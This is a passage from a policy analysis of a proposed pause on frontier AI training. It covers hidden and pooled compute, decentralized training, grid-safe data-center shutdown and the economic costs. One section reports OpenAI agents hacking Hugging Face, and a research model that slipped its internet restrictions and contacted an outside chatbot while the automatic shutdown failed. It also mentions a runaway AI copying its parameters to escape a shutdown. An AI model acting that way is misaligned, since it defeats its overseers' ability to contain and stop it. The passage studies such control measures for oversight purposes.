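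The group expects a secret project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Five counterintuitive insights*, written by one member of the group, still gives a risk of about 20 percent over ten years that such a project overtakes the deal or gets close enough to force the other side to act. Spread evenly, that is between 4 and 5 percent over two years. The risk in the first two years is probably lower, because a project with few chips needs time to catch up.

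Under Plan A, a secret project also has to catch up with declared projects that keep training larger models. In Buterin's pause, a secret project that took two years to match the frontier as it stood when the pause began would have caught up with the declared projects.

The group's estimates also depend on inspectors doing their job well. Friedman objects that each side would have to trust the other's opening declarations, the monitoring equipment and the rules for classifying chips. He has a point about the opening declarations in particular, because Epoch AI miscounted Oracle's chips by about a million H100-equivalents even though nobody was trying to deceive it.

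### Which projects fit inside the error

The next table shows the compute each aim would need as a share of a stock of 30 million H100-equivalents. The last column shows the share of that stock inspectors would have to account for before they could rule the project out.

| Aim | H100-equivalents needed | Share of the stock | Share inspectors must account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 10,000 copies of an existing model | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.003 to 0.03 percent | 99.97 to 99.997 percent |
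| Match the largest runs of mid-2026 | 13,000 to 104,000 | 0.04 to 0.35 percent | 99.65 to 99.96 percent |
| Go five times further | 130,000 to 1.04 million | 0.4 to 3.5 percent | 96.5 to 99.6 percent |

No realistic register could rule out the copies. Koopmanschap and Barten can't exclude secret facilities in a range that starts at 10,000 H100-equivalents, and 1,000 is well below that range.

The compute needed to match the frontier is also well within the uncertainty. Epoch AI's central estimate is that about 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, more than six times the most that matching the frontier would require. But smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, so a government would first have to gather enough of them into one project.

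Going well beyond the frontier with hidden compute would be harder. Unless methods improve much faster than threefold a year, a hidden project would need at least as many chips as smugglers are thought to have moved to China in two years. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that at most about a million H100-equivalents could be hidden worldwide, so one project might have to control most of them. A register that covered 99 percent of the stock would leave out 300,000, which would be enough to go well beyond the frontier if methods improved tenfold a year, but not if they improved threefold.

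A pause could therefore work reasonably well at preventing large advances by hidden projects but fail to stop one from catching up. That may be acceptable for Buterin's purposes if the models that exist when the pause begins aren't yet dangerous. But if one of those models is the reason for the pause, governments need to stop hidden projects from catching up to it.

*Five counterintuitive insights* notes that as the world builds more chips, inspectors have to account for a larger share of them to rule out the same amount of rogue compute. To exclude a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents, they would have to account for about 99.7 percent of today's stock, but about 99.96 percent of the 280 million H100-equivalents in Plan A.

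Registered chips that stay on also add to the compute available for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips do to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for such a run. Repeating one of the largest runs of mid-2026 takes about 900 million chip-hours. The 3 million H100-equivalents left running after a 90 percent cut could supply that in a year using 3.5 percent of their time, so a small error in the records of these exempt chips could matter as much as a hidden data center.

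These thresholds all assume that one project controls the missing compute and can use it together. If it were split equally among ten rival owners working alone, inspectors could miss ten times as much before any of them had enough to match the frontier.

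## Whether scattered hardware could be pooled

Rival owners who each have a tenth of a frontier cluster can't do much alone, but they could do far more by training one model together over the internet. Ordinary connections used to make this impractical. Several groups have done so since 2024, all with a tiny fraction of the compute that frontier developers use.

### Five thousand years of waiting

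To train a model faster, developers usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the data. After every batch of data, each group calculates adjustments to the model's parameters. The groups then average their adjustments and apply the result, which keeps the copies identical. Each set of adjustments is about as large as the model, and the groups share them hundreds of thousands of times in a big training run. This is practical inside a data center because the chips exchange tens or hundreds of gigabytes a second.

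Home connections are thousands of times slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model like DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange of adjustments takes about eight days. V3's training needed about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would take about 5,000 years, and the chips would be idle for nearly all of that time.

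### Sending less, and less often

The most important remedy is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes to their copies and all resume from the same updated model. Douillard's team went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI. In the V3 example, this would cut the time spent sending data from 5,000 years to about ten.

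Sites can also compress their updates by sending only the largest changes, rounding those to a few bits each, and saving the rest to add to a later update. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, made their updates more than 146 times smaller this way. Combined with 500 steps between exchanges, that would cut the sending time in the V3 example to less than a month. No large run has combined this much compression with such infrequent exchanges. Lidin and colleagues exchanged updates every 30 steps, and at that rate, with the same compression, the sending would take a little over a year. Sites can keep training while an update is being sent, so some of that time would not delay the run.

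All of this assumes that every site can hold the whole model. The parameters of a 671-billion-parameter model take up about 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits each, equal to the memory of 42 top-end gaming cards, and training needs several times more. Owners of smaller machines therefore have to split the model, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the machine with the next layers. This normally involves even more traffic, but Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, compressed that traffic about a hundredfold. The method suits larger models better, because computation grows faster than the data that machines have to pass on.

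Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered hardware, because each machine can attempt tasks and score its attempts alone, using a slightly outdated copy of the model. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by the company Prime Intellect, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. As frontier developers spend more on reinforcement learning, more of their work could run on scattered hardware. But Prime Intellect trained its next model, the larger INTELLECT-3, centrally.

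### What pooling costs

Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Based on published experiments, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same proportional effect, a run on 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a run at one site.

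That is a long extrapolation, since most experiments involve 16 copies or fewer and nobody has tried it with thousands of sites. *LACCO* (2026) reports that on a very small model, with 134 million parameters, DiLoCo's loss (a measure of prediction error) rose from 2.94 with two copies to 3.14 with 16. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) goes up to 128 copies of a similarly small model. DiLoCo's loss was 16.5 percent higher than that of ordinary training, and a newer method reduced the gap to 9.7 percent. Loss falls slowly as developers add compute, so even a gap of a few percent can mean a lot of wasted hardware. With the same number of copies, the loss rises less for larger models, which suggests that these tests overstate the problem for a big run.

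AI training can tolerate unreliable machines fairly well. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, describes a system in which a central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready, without waiting for the others. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent failures, the chips spent 86 percent of their time on useful work when divided into 16 independent groups, compared with 40 percent when run as a single group. Chips fail constantly in big data centers, so Google has its own reasons to improve these methods, and pooled projects can expect to benefit even if nobody funds research for them.

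The best evidence on gaming hardware comes from Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, helped train a model called Pluralis-8B. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The pool was 63 percent as efficient as a group of H100s in a data center, which is impressive for home connections. But its combined rated speed equaled only about 40 H100s, so it did the work of about 25 H100s in a data center.

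### The record so far

| Run | Date | Parameters | Training data (tokens) | Approximate training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² |
| INTELLECT-2 | Under way in April 2025 | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning on an existing model | Not comparable |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
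| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² |

Covenant-72B used the most compute of these. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, it answered 67.1 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much data, scored 65.6 percent. Consilience, from Nous Research, scored 24.2 percent, about the same as random guessing among four answers.

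Anyone could join the Covenant run without permission, but each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so all of them would have had to register under the draft treaty. About 17 participants contributed at a time, with a combined capacity of roughly 300 H100-equivalents.

The run also depended on companies that a government could give orders to. Participants exchanged updates through storage rented from Cloudflare, an American firm. Pluralis's run used a single gatekeeper program to admit new machines. Kryś and colleagues worried about pools with no coordinator to receive an order to stop, but both of these runs had one.

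Orion-100B, a later project, has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its developers stopped training after two days and a thousandth of the data. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the run was about 65 percent as fast as one on the same chips in a single data center. This is weak evidence about home computers, because the 48 chips were in five American data centers with much faster connections.

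No pooled training run since March appears to have used more compute than Covenant-72B. By April 2026 the company behind that model had left the network that hosted it, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* described plans for a far larger model there. The network has since produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has a seventh as many parameters as Covenant-72B. Its planned successor has 110 billion parameters, but greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes an untrained starting point with random parameters.

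A single cluster can do much more with modest resources. In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion at a time. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the run at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, on 11 large Nvidia racks for about three months. That is more than five times Covenant's total, and the hardware is equal to about 1,800 H100s. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated compute.

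### How a pause changes the race

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that pooled runs would need about five and a half years to close their thousandfold gap with frontier runs, if pooled runs kept growing 20-fold a year and frontier runs fivefold. It thought pooled runs were technically possible at frontier scale, but doubted that their organizers could gather enough hardware this decade.

Decentralized training has grown more slowly lately. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came out 15 months earlier. That is about fivefold growth a year, no faster than the frontier. Covenant-72B also used about 2,700 times less compute than the estimate for the largest runs of mid-2026, so the gap has probably widened since Epoch AI measured it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic and warns that frontier training could stop being physically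 detectable within a decade.

If pooled training runs kept growing fivefold a year during a two-year pause on frontier training, they would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end, or 1 percent of the largest runs of mid-2026. At 20-fold a year, they would reach 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 15 percent. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the faster-growing runs would roughly match those mid-2026 runs by the end of the pause.

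A pause would also remove one reason capable developers ignore pooling. Companies that can afford a data center don't need a slower, less efficient substitute, but they might if governments had switched their data centers off.

Slower progress would also make longer training runs worthwhile. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months at current rates of improvement, but would be about two years under a treaty that restricted research as well as hardware. Under Buterin's pause, the maximum would fall between the two, since he proposes no limits on research.

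However, the pause would take away most of the hardware that these networks use. Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1 and Orion-100B all ran on data-center chips. A pool could keep growing 20-fold a year only if its organizers found many machines that the pause had missed or exempted.

### Where the machines could come from

**Gaming cards** are the largest pool. If the world has 100 million of them, with an average of a twentieth of an H100's speed, their combined rated speed would be 5 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of the world's stock of AI chips. If one owner in a hundred joined a training run and left the card on for eight hours a day, the pool would average about 17,000 H100-equivalents. After a sixfold loss from pooling, it would do the work of about 3,000 H100s in one place. That would require a million volunteers, whereas Pluralis's run attracted a few hundred machines. Most gaming cards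 have much less memory than the best ones, so organizers would have to split a large model among a great many homes.

Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2020, early in the Covid pandemic. That is about what 6,000 H100s achieve at 40 percent utilization. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used for GPT-4. But Folding@home's machines worked on separate tasks and needed very little communication. Its volunteers also joined to help fight a disease, and the organizers of a banned training run could hardly advertise for help in the same way.

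**Former Ethereum miners** were left with many spare graphics cards when that blockchain stopped using them in September 2022. The network had been making roughly 900 trillion guesses a second, and a mid-range card of the time managed about 60 million, so the network had the equivalent of 15 million such cards, or very roughly 600,000 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Four years later, many of these cards have worn out or belong to gamers, who are already in the first pool. If a twentieth were still in mining sites and available, they would amount to 30,000 to 60,000 H100-equivalents. A few hundred such cards in one place would exceed the draft treaty's registration threshold.

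**Bitcoin machines** can't train models, because their chips can only do the calculation that Bitcoin uses. Epoch AI compares Bitcoin's network to a frontier AI data center by cost. The network's equipment and buildings cost about $30 billion, enough for a one-gigawatt AI site. The mining sites are more useful to AI developers than the machines. Based on the figures in that comparison, Bitcoin mining uses about 14 gigawatts, enough to run 11 million H100s. Someone would still have to obtain the H100s, so the sites matter mainly as places where heavy, steady electricity use wouldn't look unusual.

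**Data-center chips** would be the most useful hardware to pool. Epoch AI points out that many sit idle for long periods, but during a pause most idle chips would be registered and switched off. The pool would consist of chips that inspectors had missed or that fell below the registration threshold. If those came to 1 percent of today's stock, the pool would contain 300,000 H100-equivalents.

The next table compares the pools after a sixfold loss. The shares that might join are guesses, and the last row assumes that every owner takes part.

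| Pool | H100-equivalents that might join | Equivalent in one data center |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards | 17,000 | 3,000 |
| A network like Folding@home at its peak | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Former Ethereum cards | 30,000 to 60,000 | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| Bitcoin machines | None | None |
| Unregistered data-center chips | 300,000 | 50,000 |

A hidden project would need between 13,000 and 104,000 H100-equivalents in one place to match the largest runs of mid-2026 within two years. The low figure assumes that methods improve tenfold a year. None of the consumer pools is that large. The data-center pool is, but it would be too small if methods improved only threefold a year.

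Buterin's exemption for consumer hardware therefore looks reasonable for a pause of a year or two, at least for training. But the margin is not huge. If methods improved tenfold a year and one gamer in twenty joined, the gaming pool would be just about large enough.

### Making a scattered network hard to hide

Rahman, who works at MIRI, finds that networks of small unregistered sites could exceed every proposed limit on training, though the cost rises steeply as the runs get larger. The finding comes from the simulator on which MIRI based its memory limit for unregistered clusters. Rahman is much more confident about the general result than about the numbers for the largest runs.

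Scattering the hardware makes each site harder to detect, but the operation as a whole is harder to keep secret because it needs more chips than an ordinary cluster, to make up for lost efficiency, and more people to buy, install and repair them. Rahman's preferred countermeasures exploit this weakness.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and private groups | Against governments |
|---|---|---|
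| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |

A register helps because somebody who needs several times as many chips will find it harder to collect them unnoticed. It is less effective for older chips, which mostly can't support location checks and can be mixed with newer ones in a network. MIRI therefore emphasizes finding and consolidating existing chips at the start of an agreement. Whistleblower programs can also help, and they work with any hardware. Rahman suggests copying the American financial regulator's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties.

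Investigators could also trace the payments. A large network would cost millions or billions of dollars, and banks already look for customers who split a big payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules.

Watching internet traffic is less promising. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns but concedes that a competent evader might avoid detection. Rahman rates this as very ineffective because the traffic is encrypted and no heavier than what many households produce. Slowing everyone's internet connection would hinder private groups but do extreme harm to everyone else.

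Governments are the harder opponents throughout. A foreign whistleblower program can't easily reach or protect people working on a secret state project, so other countries would need spies and inspections. Finding one site can help expose the rest, but the newest training methods keep working when some sites drop out. Rahman therefore advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation instead of one at a time.

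## What it takes to switch off registered data centers and keep them off

With a good register, governments could order most of the world's AI data centers to shut down on the same day. Shutting them all down in the same minute could cause blackouts, so the speed and order of the shutdown matter. The machines would also have to stay off for a year or two and still work afterwards.

### From running jobs to cold racks

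Nobody appears to have published a schedule for closing a large AI data center for a year or more and then reopening it, so the times in this table are rough estimates based on how such sites work.

| Step | Likely time | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agree a timetable with the grid operator | Minutes to hours | A sudden drop in demand disturbs the grid |
| Stop jobs and save their state | Seconds to minutes | The halt command fails |
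| Turn off servers and racks | Minutes to hours | Backup power keeps some chips running |
| Run down the cooling | Up to an hour after the servers stop | Chips overheat if the cooling stops first |
| Disconnect and seal equipment | Days to weeks | Inspectors overlook a power supply |
| Check and maintain the site | The whole pause | Pipes corrode and batteries fail |
| Restart | Weeks | Coolant leaks, parts fail, demand surges |

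Training jobs are easy to stop because developers already plan for interruptions. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the job failed unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Developers therefore save the model and the state of its training at regular intervals so they can resume from the latest copy. For a model with a trillion parameters, that copy might be 14 terabytes, which a large cluster can write in under a minute. A job that serves customers has much less to save, but its users lose the service immediately when it stops.

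Technicians should turn off the servers before the cooling. Liquid-cooled chips can overheat within a minute or so if the coolant stops while they are working, so the pumps should run until the equipment is cold.

### How 1,500 megawatts left the grid

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a high-voltage power line in Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to reconnect the line, and the voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. Data centers in the area still switched to backup power, which cut demand on the grid by about 1,500 megawatts.

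The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, reviewed the incident in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* and traced most of the loss to a setting that counts voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, a data center with this setting switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at the third dip and didn't return for hours.

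A grid has to balance supply and demand every second. When demand suddenly falls, generators speed up and the frequency of the current rises. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines. If either rises too far, power stations disconnect to prevent damage, which can turn a surplus into a shortage and black out a region. Engineers have long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for this many data centers switching off at once.

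The grid coped with the 2024 drop in demand. Frequency rose from 60 hertz to 60.047 and settled within about four minutes. Voltage peaked at 7 percent above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off some equipment to bring it down. But NERC has since described several unexpected drops of 1,000 megawatts or more, most of them in 2024 and 2025.

A 90 percent cut would remove about 31 gigawatts of load, twenty times what Virginia lost, though from many separate grids. This estimate is based on the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, which have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and about 46 percent of the world's AI compute, suggesting a world total of about 34 gigawatts. If 10 gigawatts of load left the eastern American grid at once and frequency rose in proportion, it would rise by about 0.3 hertz. Voltage would probably cause trouble sooner, because data centers are concentrated in a few areas.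 A single site could soon cause a drop on the scale of Virginia's, since the five largest planned sites will average 1.8 gigawatts.

### Switching off in stages

American grid regulators are already preparing for large data centers to switch on and off. In May 2026, the regulator NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at the highest of three levels. It found that most utilities and grid operators lacked adequate procedures for these customers. It recommends finding out how fast each data center can raise or lower its demand, in megawatts per minute, and setting up direct communication with the people who run it. The recommendations are not mandatory, but grid companies had to report on their progress by August 3.

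In California, CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026) proposes limits on how quickly large customers can change their demand. Texas has adopted rules on how well large computing sites must ride through brief disturbances, and a NERC draft paper suggests using them as a baseline elsewhere, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. These measures are meant to prevent accidents, but an orderly shutdown would need much of the same preparation, especially agreed rates for reducing demand and a direct line to each control room.

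The alert could also help governments compile a register. It recommends that utilities ask what each site does, including how much of its work is AI training, inference or cryptocurrency mining. NERC is working to register computing sites that draw 20 megawatts or more, if they connect at high voltage and contain more than 1 megawatt of IT equipment. This registration would cover most of the American sites that matter for a 90 percent cut.

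A staged shutdown could still be quick. Shutting down 31 gigawatts evenly over 24 hours would remove about 22 megawatts of demand a minute worldwide. At that rate, removing as much demand as Virginia lost almost at once would take more than an hour. Demand in the United States alone rises and falls by more than 100 gigawatts on a summer day, so grid operators can handle large changes if they know about them in advance.

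Governments would probably want to stop the most dangerous clusters within minutes and take the rest offline over several hours. During those hours, an uncooperative owner could copy a model's parameters to another site. If the emergency is a runaway AI, the AI could do the same.

If every data center halted its jobs within a minute, most of the demand for power would disappear even before the power was cut, because an idle chip draws only a fraction of the power of a busy one. Engineers could soften the drop by running meaningless calculations on the chips and tapering them off, but inspectors would then have to confirm that the calculations were meaningless.

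### Keeping the machines off

In Virginia the computers apparently kept running throughout, so cutting a data center's connection to the grid may not shut it down. Batteries take over instantly and carry the load until backup generators start. The generators typically have fuel for a day or more, and trucks can bring more. Some sites also have their own gas turbines.

Koopmanschap and Barten note that a facility's operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point. This works only if that point lies between the chips and every source of power, including the generators. Otherwise inspectors also have to disable the generators or disconnect the racks. In one common design, each battery system serves 2 to 5 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt site would have 200 to 500 battery systems to isolate.

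A closed site still needs some electricity for fire alarms, cameras, pumps and humidity control. If inspectors allowed a one-gigawatt site 1 percent of its normal supply, it would have 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the fastest case, a hidden project would need only 13,000 to match the largest models of mid-2026. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the site's main meter. They would need separate meters and seals on the circuits that feed the racks, and cameras to show that nobody has run a new cable.

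Removing a vital part from each rack, such as its power supplies or network switches, and storing the parts elsewhere would make cheating slower and easier to notice. It would also make the restart slower, and some parts would break or go missing.

Shutting down roughly 540 sites might cut compute by 90 percent, if the sites not yet in Epoch AI's database average about 30 megawatts. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock would take about ten people per site, or 5,400 in total, roughly twice the staff of the IAEA. Cameras and remote meters could reduce that number, but governments would have to train many of the inspectors before an emergency began.

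Somebody also has to maintain the equipment while it is off. Still water corrodes pipes and grows bacteria, batteries lose their charge, and damp air damages circuit boards. The owner's technicians know the site best, but they are also best able to restart it secretly, so inspectors would have to accompany them.

Restarting would take longer than stopping. The cloud company CoreWeave said in 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, though it later cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Reconnecting machines already in place should be quicker per rack, but hundreds of sites would compete for the same technicians and spare parts. Power demand would again have to change gradually, because large computing sites can cause similar grid problems when they come back online, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data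 Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. The first pause followed a July incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Staff restarted other work one job at a time, after checking whether each could resume safely, and the company acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

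OpenAI also set a timetable for future emergencies, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they have to pause the run.

On September 20, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools by its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that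 it resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company's *Control Room* explains that the models also stop if the system breaks down. This is the right design for an emergency stop, because a failure leaves the models off.

A global pause would be much harder in almost every respect. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed even though the company controlled all the jobs it wanted to stop and its staff had every reason to make the stop work. No outsider had to confirm that the jobs had stopped, the chips stayed on and available for other work, and the company decided for itself when to resume. Governments that wanted to be able to pause reliably would have to rehearse, perhaps by closing a few real data centers for a day each year.

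### Who uses the chips

Buterin worries most about frontier developers, but Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The next table combines its estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide with the median figures for each developer from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which add up to 6.1 million. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. The table applies the same split to the other four, which is an assumption.

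| Use, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training at the five developers | 3 million | 19 percent |
| Running the five developers' models for users | 3 million | 19 percent |
| Everything else | 10 million | 62 percent |

If only 12 million H100-equivalents were running, which Epoch AI considers possible, the five developers' share was about half. It has probably grown since then, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry.

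"Everything else" includes the systems that choose what people see on social media. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and outside analysts thought about half of its AI compute went to recommendations and advertising in the middle of that year. Google gives about half of its AI compute to its cloud business, which serves other companies and sells access to Google's own models. The category also includes smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and work on biology, robotics, images and sound.

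Frontier training could therefore stop completely while four-fifths of the world's AI compute kept running. A 90 percent cut would be much less targeted. Even if it shut down all the compute the five developers used, it would still have to take more than half of the world's total from other users. At the end of 2025, it would have left 1.6 million H100-equivalents for the whole world, slightly less than OpenAI alone was using.

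If everyone lost the same share, OpenAI would have had about 174,000 H100-equivalents left, roughly what it had in the spring of 2024. But it now has around a billion users, so most would face long waits, strict limits or simpler models. Social media and advertising would be disrupted less, because Meta and Google could return to simpler recommendation systems. Their sites would keep working, though the companies would probably sell fewer advertisements. Cloud customers who had built a product on a rented model might have nothing to sell.

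### What a year without the chips would cost

Rent is a good starting point for estimating the cost of a pause, because it shows what people will pay to use a chip for a year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when it had an average of about 1 million H100-equivalents. That is about $16,000 per H100-equivalent for the year, or $1.80 an hour. Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data center, which has 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. If that part is as large as Colossus 1, the rent is up to about $25,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI thinks this price may include a large premium.

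A 90 percent cut would idle 27 million of today's roughly 30 million H100-equivalents. The next table shows the estimated loss of world output in the first year, in billions of dollars.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost AI services, at $10,000, $16,000 or $25,000 per H100-equivalent | 270 | 430 | 675 |
| Value to users beyond what they pay, at 0, 50 or 100 percent of the line above | 0 | 215 | 675 |
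| Workers and factories left idle when AI investment stops, at 20, 40 or 70 percent of $1 trillion | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| Guarding and maintaining the sites | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Electricity saved | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| **Total** | **455** | **1,035** | **2,050** |

These totals are about 0.4, 0.9 and 1.8 percent of the world's annual output. For comparison, world output fell by about 3 percent in 2020, the first year of the Covid pandemic.

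The percentages in the second and third lines are guesses, and they account for much of the range. Many people would pay more for AI than they do now, but nobody knows how much more. The third line starts from Epoch AI's estimate that companies are investing in AI at a rate of almost $1 trillion a year. If that investment stopped, some builders, electricians and engineers would soon find other work, so the loss would be only the time they and their equipment sat idle. The loss would be smaller if governments let construction and chip production continue, but the overhang would be larger.

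The second year could cost more than the first, because the stock of chips would have kept growing. If lost services and their extra value to users double in the middle and high cases, and the cost of idle workers and factories halves in all three, a two-year pause would cost about $0.8 trillion in the low case, $2.5 trillion in the middle case and $5.1 trillion in the high case. The high figure may be too high, because a larger supply of chips would normally bring rents down.

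The totals don't include the chips' loss of value as a separate item, because rents already cover it. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the world's AI data centers cost about $1 trillion to build, and perhaps two-thirds of that went to computing equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, the idle 90 percent would lose about $120 billion in value a year. The loss would be smaller if the pause also stopped chip production, because chips lose value mainly when better ones come out.

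The economic loss would be uneven across countries. Epoch AI finds that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. But much of the equipment is imported, and GDP doesn't count imports. If orders stopped, a large part of the lost production would be in Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the processors and memory.

Even the middle estimate is small compared with the disaster that Buterin's pause is meant to prevent. Thirty years of world output at today's level is worth about $3,500 trillion. A pause that cost $2.5 trillion would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of losing all that output by 0.07 percentage points, or about one in 1,400. The economic objection is therefore strongest if the pause does nothing to reduce the risk, or if governments repeatedly order pauses for false alarms.

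### Debts, contracts and share prices

Many of the losses in the headlines would be transfers, in which one party loses what another gains. If an AI company stops paying rent on a cluster that is off, it keeps the money the cloud company loses. If a data center owner defaults on a loan, the lender bears a loss the owner would otherwise have borne. Adding these losses to the table would count the cost of the same idle chips twice.

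Similarly, an owner that has agreed to pay for electricity even if it goes unused would keep paying, which would protect the power company. If a court or government released the owner from the contract, households and other businesses might have to pay for the power stations and lines that utilities built for the data center. But the sudden surplus of electricity would lower market prices for everyone else.

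The total value of shares would probably fall by much more than the output lost in two years, since share prices reflect profits that investors expect decades from now. Most of that fall wouldn't be lost output, but it could reduce output, because people who feel poorer spend less and banks that have lost money on data center loans lend less to everyone. A financial crisis could push the cost well above the high estimate.

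The largest owners are better placed to survive a pause than smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI projected in June that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. That would leave them little spare cash at the start of a pause, but stopping construction would free up most of the cash from their operations. Smaller cloud companies have no search engine or online store to support them. Many have borrowed to buy chips and depend on renting them out to repay the loans, so they could fail within months.

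### Who would compensate the owners

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but courts have often allowed it to stop a dangerous activity without paying. Owners would sue, and the cases could outlast the pause. Settling the terms of compensation in advance would avoid much of this litigation.

Replacing all the lost rent would cost about $430 billion a year. Covering only the owners' fixed costs would take about $175 billion a year, made up of $120 billion for equipment depreciation and $55 billion for interest, assuming a rate of 6 percent on the roughly $900 billion invested in the idle sites. Governments could save enough to cover one year of these fixed costs by charging 3.5 percent on $1 trillion of annual AI investment for five years. The industry would then pay for its own insurance, although it would pass some of the cost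 on to customers through higher prices.

Compensating owners in proportion to their hardware would send about 71 percent of the money to five American companies that are among the richest in the world, and taxpayers might reasonably object. A cheaper scheme could pay only the smaller owners, which would cost about $50 billion a year, and leave the five to rely on the cash they saved by not building.

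Paying owners for idle chips would also help inspectors find the chips. If owners can claim only for hardware registered before the emergency, declaring a small cluster becomes free insurance against a shutdown. Owners might also declare obsolete or broken chips to collect the money, so inspectors would have to test a sample. The offer would do little to persuade a government that was hiding chips for military use, but it could get many of the small private owners, who are hardest to find, to register.

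## What would keep running during a pause

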